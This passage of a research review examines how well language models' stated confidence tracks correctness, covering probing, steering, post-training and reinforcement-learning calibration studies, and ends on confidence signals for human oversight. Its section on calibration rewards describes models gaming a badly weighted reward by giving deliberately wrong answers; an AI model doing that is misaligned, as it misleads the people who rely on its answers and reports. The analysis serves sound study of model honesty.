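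Kumaran tried to separate these explanations by removing the token evidence from the ratings. A linear regression predicted each rating from the calibrated token probability, and the analysis kept only the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted rating. This tests whether, when two answers have the same token probability, the one with the higher rating is more likely to be correct or the model is more likely to commit to it. Kumaran argues that if ratings are noisy estimates of correctness and the model abstains when they fall below a threshold, the residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor commitment.

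The part of the phrase ratings that token probability could not predict had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. The part of the token probability that the ratings could not predict had a median AUROC of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. The two residuals therefore predicted abstention about equally well, but only the token-probability residual predicted whether the answer was right. Also controlling for the difficulty of the SimpleQA questions made almost no difference.

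The argument about noise has a gap, however. If the model applies its threshold to the noisy rating, the noise affects the decision. Suppose the evidence for every answer warrants 70% confidence, random noise turns this into 60% or 80%, and the model abstains at 60%. The residual is then all noise, yet it predicts abstention perfectly without predicting correctness at all, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The test rules out noise that enters only when the model writes its rating, with the decision based on a cleaner estimate. It doesn't rule out a threshold on a noisy estimate that both the rating and the decision use.

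The rating and the decision came from separate requests without random sampling, and neither prompt contained the other response. The part they share must therefore come from something about the question and answer that pushed both in the same direction without making the answer more likely to be right. It could be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or a sincere but mistaken judgement of correctness. For example, a model might give high ratings to its answers on familiar topics and also release those answers, even when familiarity is a poor guide to accuracy on those questions. In both cases, the part of the rating that goes beyond the token evidence does not help anyone relying on the rating to find errors.

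### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment with Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode. Kumaran also added hard questions to the earlier sets, taken from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions with free-form answers. Phrase ratings again predicted abstention better than correctness, in 15 of 16 cases, with a median difference of 0.16.

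However, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compute the latter. For Gemini, the token score had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on the two easier sets (0.69 against 0.64 on SimpleQA and 0.74 against 0.68 on MMLU-Pro) and a lower one on the two harder sets (0.58 against 0.63 and 0.55 against 0.62). For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and the token score had 0.54.

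This fits the saturation of answer-token probabilities after written reasoning. Kumaran measured these probabilities 95% of the way through the reasoning or just after it, when much of the uncertainty may already have gone. After Kumaran controlled for correctness and token evidence, the ratings kept a median of 87% of their power to predict abstention, but that figure means less here than it did for direct answers because the token score measured the evidence so poorly. For users of a reasoning model, asking for its confidence may work better than reading token probabilities, even if the reply partly reflects something other than correctness.

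### Reading and steering the decision

Kumaran could also examine the activations of the Gemma models. Probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token just after its answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen the abstention prompt. The best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations (their cosine similarity was −0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction). Both ratings and the token probability together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations held information about it that those measures lacked.

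The decision probe reached only 0.68 at the last token of the question. Kumaran takes this to mean that the signal appears mostly after the model has committed to an answer. But that token comes before the list of options, so the signal could equally appear while the model reads them.

The steering test used the average difference in activations between the 100 answers with the highest phrase ratings and the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran built a similar direction from token probabilities and removed the overlap, leaving a direction specific to the ratings. He then added this direction to Gemma 4's activations at the end of the abstention prompt for 200 separate questions. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate. Steering towards high confidence lowered it by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Steering with the direction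 specific to token probabilities also changed the abstention rate.

Changing activity linked to the ratings can change whether Gemma 4 abstains, so the association between ratings and abstention is more than a coincidence. As Kumaran acknowledges, this doesn't show that the written rating itself has any effect. The experiment compared steered runs with unsteered ones. Steering along random directions at the same strength would show how specific the effect is. Kumaran did not run the steering test on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate.

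### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Stated confidence can't follow a continuous margin closely if the model uses only a few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a revision of *Rescaling confidence*, found that six models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 values on a 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of the answers it gave 100 were right. Dai and Wang suspect that the models favour round numbers partly because such numbers are common in their training text.

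Round numbers were less common on unusual scales but still overrepresented. When the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the replies were multiples of five, which make up 20% of that range. On a scale from 3 to 38, more than half of the replies were multiples of five, and up to 21% were clearly outside the range. Sampling at *T* = 1 made little difference for GPT-5.2, which still gave a round number 88% of the time on the ordinary scale.

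Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave the best efficiency (meta-d′/d′) for every model. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 had the lowest meta-d′. Raising the bottom of the 0 to 100 scale to 60 reduced the ratio to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for Qwen3-30B, because the models kept giving numbers near 100 instead of using the whole new range.

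These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The formula Dai and Wang give for meta-d′ is the formula for Type 2 d′, which Barrett and colleagues rejected because it changes with the threshold for high confidence. Dai and Wang set that threshold at 0.9 or 0.95 after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on a 0–100 scale, which passes the 0.9 threshold, but 0.875 on a 60–100 scale, which doesn't. A model that gave the same replies on both scales would therefore get a different meta-d′ on each. The AUROC would be a better test because it needs no threshold.

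Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where it wrote 100, so a reply of 100 barely distinguished right from wrong answers. If that were true within each question set, Gemini's AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. The clustering at 100 is better supported, since it also appears in Kumaran's data, where Gemma 4 wrote 100 for nearly every MMLU-Pro question.

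### Thirty models on ten tasks

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest direct comparison of models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. It covers 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two free-form tasks. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

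Across individual answers, the average correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen option was 0.135, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both signals over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. This higher figure shows only that combinations with high average probabilities also tend to have high average ratings, so it is of little use to someone who needs to know which of one model's answers are doubtful.

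The figure may be low partly because Zhang and colleagues correlated ratings with probabilities, which bunch up near 1 for many instruction-tuned models. The margins behind those probabilities could be more spread out. But Kumaran's rank correlations were also weak, and bunching hardly affects them because they depend only on order.

Instruction tuning made the ratings less calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191 for base models. The correlation with token probability was slightly higher after tuning (0.172 against 0.118), although that difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of a model's ratings explained more than its family or version did. Models that used more of the scale had higher correlations, but their ratings were also further from the probabilities in value. They compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, in which many internal states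 produce the same number.

Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks before the question all raised the models' confidence ratings and weakened their link with the token probabilities. Telling the models to report their final-layer probabilities had no significant effect.

Even rough ratings can be useful when there are many of them. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1-nano. An ordinary majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's rating raised accuracy to 78.3% with a 0–10 scale and 75.3% with a three-level scale. The settings used different prompts, which may explain some of the gain.

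### Vision models that always say 90%

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gives an extreme case of clustering. The small model Qwen2-VL-2B was asked to identify the food in 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous then blurred, compressed, darkened, tilted or otherwise degraded the same photographs, producing 19 versions of the test. The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all of them. On the darkest images, its average stated confidence was still 0.87, although its accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

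On the clean photographs, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence. Ferdous calls that difference statistically robust, but the model was right on 99 of the 100 clean photographs, so both figures depend on where a single wrong answer ranks. Resampling the same photographs cannot show how the two signals would rank other errors.

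Versions with more errors give a better idea of the difference:

| Images | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The token score's advantage was consistent until the images became very dark, when it disappeared. On those images, average token confidence had fallen by only 0.057, while accuracy had fallen by 77 percentage points. Ferdous therefore recommends a separate check of image quality for dark pictures. The other model, SmolVLM, produced a readable confidence figure for only one of five trial requests. Ferdous used one prompt template per model, and another wording might have produced more varied numbers.

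### Hedging in words

Most users never ask for a number and see only phrases such as "I think" or "probably". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, developed a way to test whether those phrases match the model's uncertainty. For each claim *A* in a reply, they compare two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, dec(*A*), is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, as another language model estimates it. Confidence, conf(*A*), is the share of 20 further sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. A reply with *N* claims scores

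$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

If a reader would take a model's "I think it was 1961" to mean a 0.7 chance of being right, and 18 of the 20 samples agree on 1961, the score is 1 − |0.7 − 0.9|, or 0.8. The score falls when the model hedges an answer that most samples agree on or sounds sure of one that few do. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

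A model that is confident about most questions would get a high average just by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore give every level of confidence the same weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Three Gemini and two GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on factual questions with an ordinary prompt, because they never hedged. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, the best results were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

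If confidence levels have equal weight, a model that hedged every answer so that it sounded exactly 50% likely would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, which is higher than even the 0.70 reported. A model can therefore rise above 0.5 by hedging more, even if it doesn't hedge the right answers. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative, and Yona and colleagues found it weak. Models hedged answers in which they had high confidence and didn't hedge many in which they had low confidence. The researchers also excluded replies in which the model declined to answer, about 10% of those to the hedging prompt, although declining is a way to express doubt.

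Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets and found similar results. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty helped only a little. In their method, one language model writes instructions for another to reflect on its confidence and include its doubts in the answer. These instructions improved the match between wording and sample agreement by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

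The scores depend on how well a language model can judge the force of a hedge. Liu and colleagues checked the earlier scoring prompt against a survey of how people read hedges and found a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their own prompt. Their measure of confidence has a different weakness. They describe producing the 20 comparison answers with a beam search, which looks for the most probable wordings. If each wording counts once, the result is not the share of random samples that agree. In the earlier example, three of the four wordings "US", "USA", "America" and "Canada" name the United States, which gives 75%, although the model's probability for that country is 60%.

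Liu and colleagues also found that methods for making confidence match accuracy can make hedges less faithful. The two aims differ whenever a model repeats the same error. If all 20 samples contain the same misconception, a faithful reply would state it without hedging, while a reply calibrated to accuracy would express doubt.

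## Interventions on activations and training

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. Researchers also use three techniques to study a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Probing trains a small classifier to read a property, such as correctness, from the activations. This is still correlational, but the other two techniques can show cause and effect. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to test whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to measure how the output shifts.

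### Steering a model towards or away from abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models in four phases on 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled probability of each chosen option and, in a separate request, asked for a confidence rating in words. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

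GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-phase token probability predicted these abstentions far better than did the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could retrieve relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was about 77%. But accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. In Kumaran's other study, this signal had an AUROC of 0.74 on SimpleQA. If scores were normally distributed, a strict cut-off on a signal with that AUROC would have reached about 80% accuracy at the same abstention rate, so GPT-4o's decisions followed its token probabilities only loosely.

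The third phase of the study by Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B. For questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they subtracted the probability of abstaining from that of the best real option. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over 25 questions where this difference was large and 25 where it was small, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. Steering towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy on the questions it answered. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, with 59.2% accuracy on the questions it answered.

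A mediation analysis, which splits an effect among the routes it might take, attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence. Another 26.2% went through a change in policy, meaning how readily Gemma abstains at a given confidence. These percentages aren't shares of a whole, because a direct effect about 39% as large as the total also remained. (The analysis uses a nonlinear model, in which the parts need not add up.)

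The 67% figure is also partly circular. The "shift in confidence" is the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose its top-scoring option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. The supposed cause therefore already includes most of the outcome. The steering direction came from the same difference. The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but is weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence in the answer. A cleaner test would apply the same direction to the first-phase prompt, which has no option to abstain, and check whether the answer's probability rises. Kumaran's steering experiment on Gemma 4 partly avoids this circularity because its direction came from ratings that the model gave without any mention of abstention.

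In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o's abstentions depended about equally on the threshold and on its first-phase token probability. Ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted rule says that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

$$\text{threshold}=1.80\times\text{confidence}-97.6$$

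with both in per cent. A threshold of 60% therefore required a confidence of about 88%, and a threshold of 80% required almost 99%. As with Qwen in the contrast task, the instruction moved the criterion without setting it to the stated number. Gemma hardly abstained at all under the original wording, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

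In all four models, stated confidence and token probability each predicted abstention after controlling for the other. The two correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did, so what it added to the prediction of abstention was not mainly better information about whether answers were correct. This fits the view that stated confidence partly reflects commitment to an answer.

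### When the model forms its rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or has already done so by the time it finishes its answer. The prompt contains the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model writes its rating. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so at the line break the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating.

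In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon was most effective at later layers, 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Replacing the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions reduced confident ratings to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly reversed this drop.

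Kumaran and colleagues moved activations at the line break between questions to test whether they hold only the content of the answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating for a high-confidence one, and activations from a high-confidence question raised the rating for a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The line break therefore holds information about confidence that transfers to a different question and answer.

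In a last set of tests, they blocked the flow of information between particular tokens. Blocking the flow from the question and answer to the final colon changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, so the model apparently does not reassess the answer at the colon. Blocking the flow from the line break to the colon changed about 21%. This effect was clear, but it left most ratings unchanged and appeared only with a short prompt. The longer prompt put more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, and confidence information could reach the colon through them. Some of those tokens could also have received information directly from the answer after the request had appeared. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call the stored rating the dominant route but not the only one.

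The model stores more than a copy of its token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, which produces the logits for the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. This is the most direct evidence that stated confidence is not simply a readout of the evidence margin behind the answer, though the study did not measure that margin.

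The researchers interpret the additional information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but their results only partly support this. Activations can explain more of the *rating* without containing more information about *correctness*, and Gemma's ratings predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's mean log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The rest of the rating could equally reflect familiarity with the topic or a habit of giving certain ratings.

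### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used separate probes to predict accuracy and stated confidence in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The accuracy probe predicted how often a model would solve a problem, using activations from a prompt that only asked for a solution. The confidence probe used activations from a prompt that asked the model how likely it was to solve the problem and told it not to try. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations encode how likely it is to be right, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this.

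Two signals can be correlated even when the probes that read them have perpendicular directions. For example, if two parts of a model's activations usually rise and fall together and each probe reads a different part, the directions are perpendicular but the readings are strongly correlated. The measured angle also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between average activations, under the prompt that asked only for confidence, the cosine similarity reached 0.26. This is a real overlap, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, they also compared sets of ten directions for each signal, and these were about as far apart as random sets.

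When a third prompt asked for a confidence rating and a solution together, the two directions pointed against each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes its own effort for a sign of success. But the prompt asks for the rating *before* the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must come from the instruction to do both tasks, not from the reasoning. This result may have little bearing on the more common prompts that ask for a rating after the answer.

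Steering along the confidence direction smoothly changed the confidence that models stated. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% at one steering extreme and 99% at the other. Directions found with mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general-knowledge questions, and directions from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

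Miao and Ungar used this control to improve calibration. For each problem, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of success, and the system steers the model by the amount that makes its average stated confidence match that estimate. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures come from averages of 50 replies. Stated confidence can thus follow an internal estimate of accuracy, but all the information comes from the probe, so printing the probe's estimate should be about as well calibrated. They report calibration only for mathematics, so it is unclear whether the accuracy probe would work on other subjects.

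Both studies find that stated confidence has its own representation in the activations, that changing this representation changes the reply, and that it differs from the signal that produces the answer. They disagree about whether stated confidence is a sophisticated assessment of the answer, as Kumaran's group concludes, or a report that does not reflect the model's knowledge, as Miao and Ungar conclude. The tasks explain some of the disagreement, because Gemma rated an answer it had already given, which left something to assess and store, while the smaller models predicted their success on a problem they had not attempted. Ratings with an AUROC of 0.71 also fit neither description well, since they contain real information about correctness but less than the token probabilities do. Measuring the angle between the accuracy and confidence directions at Gemma's line break would compare the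 two accounts directly.

### Components that inflate the rating

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of the network that raise confidence ratings. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer a factual question, then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. They measured the tendency to sound sure as the average logit of numbers from 70 upwards minus the average logit of numbers up to 30. This margin between high and low ratings is distinct from the evidence margin behind the answer.

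In one study, researchers made a second version of each prompt that replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one. They selected the cases in which the model was confident in its wrong answer but much less confident in the correct one, and traced which components accounted for the drop. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections in each network reproduced most of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the tendency to prefer high numbers. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across question sets.

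Zhao and colleagues next changed the top ten components on every question, not just the selected questions. Steering cut Qwen's ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. Replacing the components' activations with a fixed average cut Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. ECE fell less on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, by at most 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

The fixed average gave Llama a lower ECE than moderate steering (0.018 against 0.063) but a higher Brier score (0.161 against 0.146). The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so the fixed average's better calibration must have come with worse discrimination. A network that receives the same activations for every question will tend to give every answer a similar rating, much like Cacioli's flat model. Moderate steering is the more useful repair because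 it keeps more of the differences between questions.

These components act at the last token before the rating, the same stage at which Gemma turns its stored confidence into words. The two results are compatible if the model assesses its answer after giving it and later components add a general bias towards high ratings. Nobody has yet shown both steps in one model.

### What post-training changes

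OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that post-training worsened the model's calibration, but calibration alone doesn't reveal how. Post-training might have stretched all the margins, which temperature scaling could reverse, or it might have changed their order, which temperature scaling cannot fix when there are only two options.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) examined both possibilities in six open base models and their post-trained versions. The models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, and statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false. The signed evidence margin was the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other, and d′ measured how well this margin separated the two classes. Laubrock used probes to measure how much of the same information the activations contained.

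The probes identified AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple word counts did as well or better, so the task requires little insight. The models' own margins were often near zero or negative. A negative margin means that the model favoured "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The effect varied, and d′ fell under all three prompts in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type.

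For negated statements, post-training mostly helped. The probes were at or near the maximum d′ of 4.54 both before and after it, but some base models seemed to ignore the word "not". Some of the results for the models' own margins were:

| Judgement | Model | d′, base | d′, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Authorship, textbook summaries | Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 |
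| Authorship, textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Laubrock also told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity (d′). In many of the 72 comparisons, the criterion could hardly shift because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text. Among the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion shifted reliably in every one and d′ in only 3. Stating a base rate therefore comes much closer to shifting only the criterion than changing the sampling temperature does. The separation isn't perfect, since d′ changed reliably in 28 of all 72 comparisons.

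Margins shifted much more in most of the post-trained models than in the base models. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer's margins would all shift by ln 16, or 2.77. The shift was 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. At the upper end, that multiplies the odds by more than 50,000. Naming the human share first roughly halved the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, from 10.65 to 5.61. Margins also varied much more between texts after post-training. Post-trained models thus give more extreme margins in general, which helps to explain why their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1.

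To find where the change happened, Laubrock exchanged activations between base models and versions that had completed only the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Halfway through the layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, exchanging the activations at the text being judged had no effect on authorship judgements, while exchanging them at the question and answer cue that followed transferred the whole difference between the versions. Post-training had mostly changed how the model turns its information into an answer. The results were less clear-cut in earlier layers, and for negated statements, post-training also changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement itself.

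Training data can set the direction of this readout. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. On new news texts from the same source, d′ rose to 4.28, compared with 0.13 after training with random labels. It rose to 2.18 for local newspaper articles and 1.39 for textbook summaries. On chat messages it fell to −0.58, because features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chat. The models judged other people's texts, not their own answers. Training a model to judge its own answers could have the same problem if the signs of an error differ between subjects.

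### Teaching a model its own success rate

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to state a more informative confidence. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times and was then fine-tuned to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Although the title refers to agreement among samples, the target depends on an answer key, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5%.

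The preregistered version of the training failed. To avoid teaching Gemma wrong answers, Cacioli used only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right. Nearly all of those had high targets, so Gemma learned to output 95% every time, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change that was not preregistered, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets in shuffled order gave 0.501, so practice in stating numbers did not by itself cause the improvement.

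The retrained model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22.3% of those it rated at 5%, so its stated confidence was 17 to 18 percentage points too extreme at both ends. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy had fallen just as far in the failed version, whose training data contained no wrong answers, so training on wrong answers can't be the main reason. A probe on the original model's last layer had already reached an AUROC of 0.805, so the training transferred much of the available information into words but added none that a probe could not find.

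Transfer to MMLU, which was not part of the training, was weak, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but Gemma is very unlikely to have learned that much from 2,000 trivia questions. The training had changed the format of Gemma's replies, and Cacioli had to score each version of the model with a different program, so the accuracy figure needs replication.

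### Rewards for calibrated reports

Reinforcement learning offers another way, by letting the model answer, state its confidence and receive a reward that depends on both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced the most widely used version, called RLCR. With *z* = 1 for a right answer, *z* = 0 for a wrong one, and *c* as the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*. For *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 0.95 gives 0.43. The expected reward of an honest report is *p*², so it also rises when the model is right more often.

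The balance between the two terms matters because too large a penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the penalty counted double, an honest report on a question with *p* = 0.3 would score 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, while an answer the model knows to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, would score 0. This strategy would not help on easy questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of gaming in practice, with badly designed rewards reducing accuracy mostly on harder questions.

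In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward algebraically identical to RLCR's. Accuracy on factual questions stayed about the same (34.5% before and 35.8% after), while the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated its overall accuracy of 35.8% would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's confidence numbers do distinguish between right and wrong answers. Before training, right and wrong answers both led mostly to high numbers in the last layer, but afterwards many wrong answers led to low ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

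The same kind of training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

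The explanation is that the models rarely state low confidence before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model outputs, and Wang and colleagues proved that the push towards any number is proportional to how often the model already states it. For example, if a model gets a question right half the time and states a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.5, the push towards 0.5 is about 25 times weaker when it states 0.5 in 1% of replies than when it does so in half of them. Guo's model may have avoided this problem because it was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions, so low numbers would have been rewarded often, but nobody has tested this.

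Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer to the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the samples are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training data contain equal numbers of answers for every target value, which avoids the problem that made Cacioli's first attempt fail. The model learns to state its confidence from all the answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones. The extra stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

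Newer methods change what the reward covers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats stated confidence as unreliable. It instead rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, so that agreement becomes a better signal of correctness. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) does use stated confidence, both during the model's reasoning and for its final answer, where the model gives a number.

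Some of these gains carry over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, and their 16 test sets included general reasoning questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports better calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but calibration error on those tasks often remained large, and the trained models could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

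## Tests of confidence signals for human oversight

People who oversee a model can rarely check everything it writes, so a confidence signal is useful if it identifies the answers most likely to be wrong. How much it helps depends on its AUROC, but also on how much effort a check takes, how much harm a missed error does, how common errors are, and whether reviewers can correct them.

### When a check is worth its cost

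Suppose a review costs *r*, an error that nobody catches costs *e*, and an answer has probability *p* of being right. Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*e*. If review catches every error, reviewing costs *r* and nothing more. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p<1-\frac{r}{e}$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 0.95. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other when the probabilities are calibrated. Miscalibration changes which threshold is best. If a model overstates its chance of being right by 10 points, a threshold of 0.95 on its reported confidence lets through answers with only an 85% chance of being right.

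If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a signal that flags 80% of the errors and 20% of the right answers sends reviewers 80 errors and 180 right answers. Errors make up 31% of these 260 answers. Reviewers never see the other 740, of which 20 (2.7%) are wrong. With *r* = 1 per review and *e* = 20 per missed error, the total loss is 260 + 400 = 660, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything and 2,000 for reviewing nothing.

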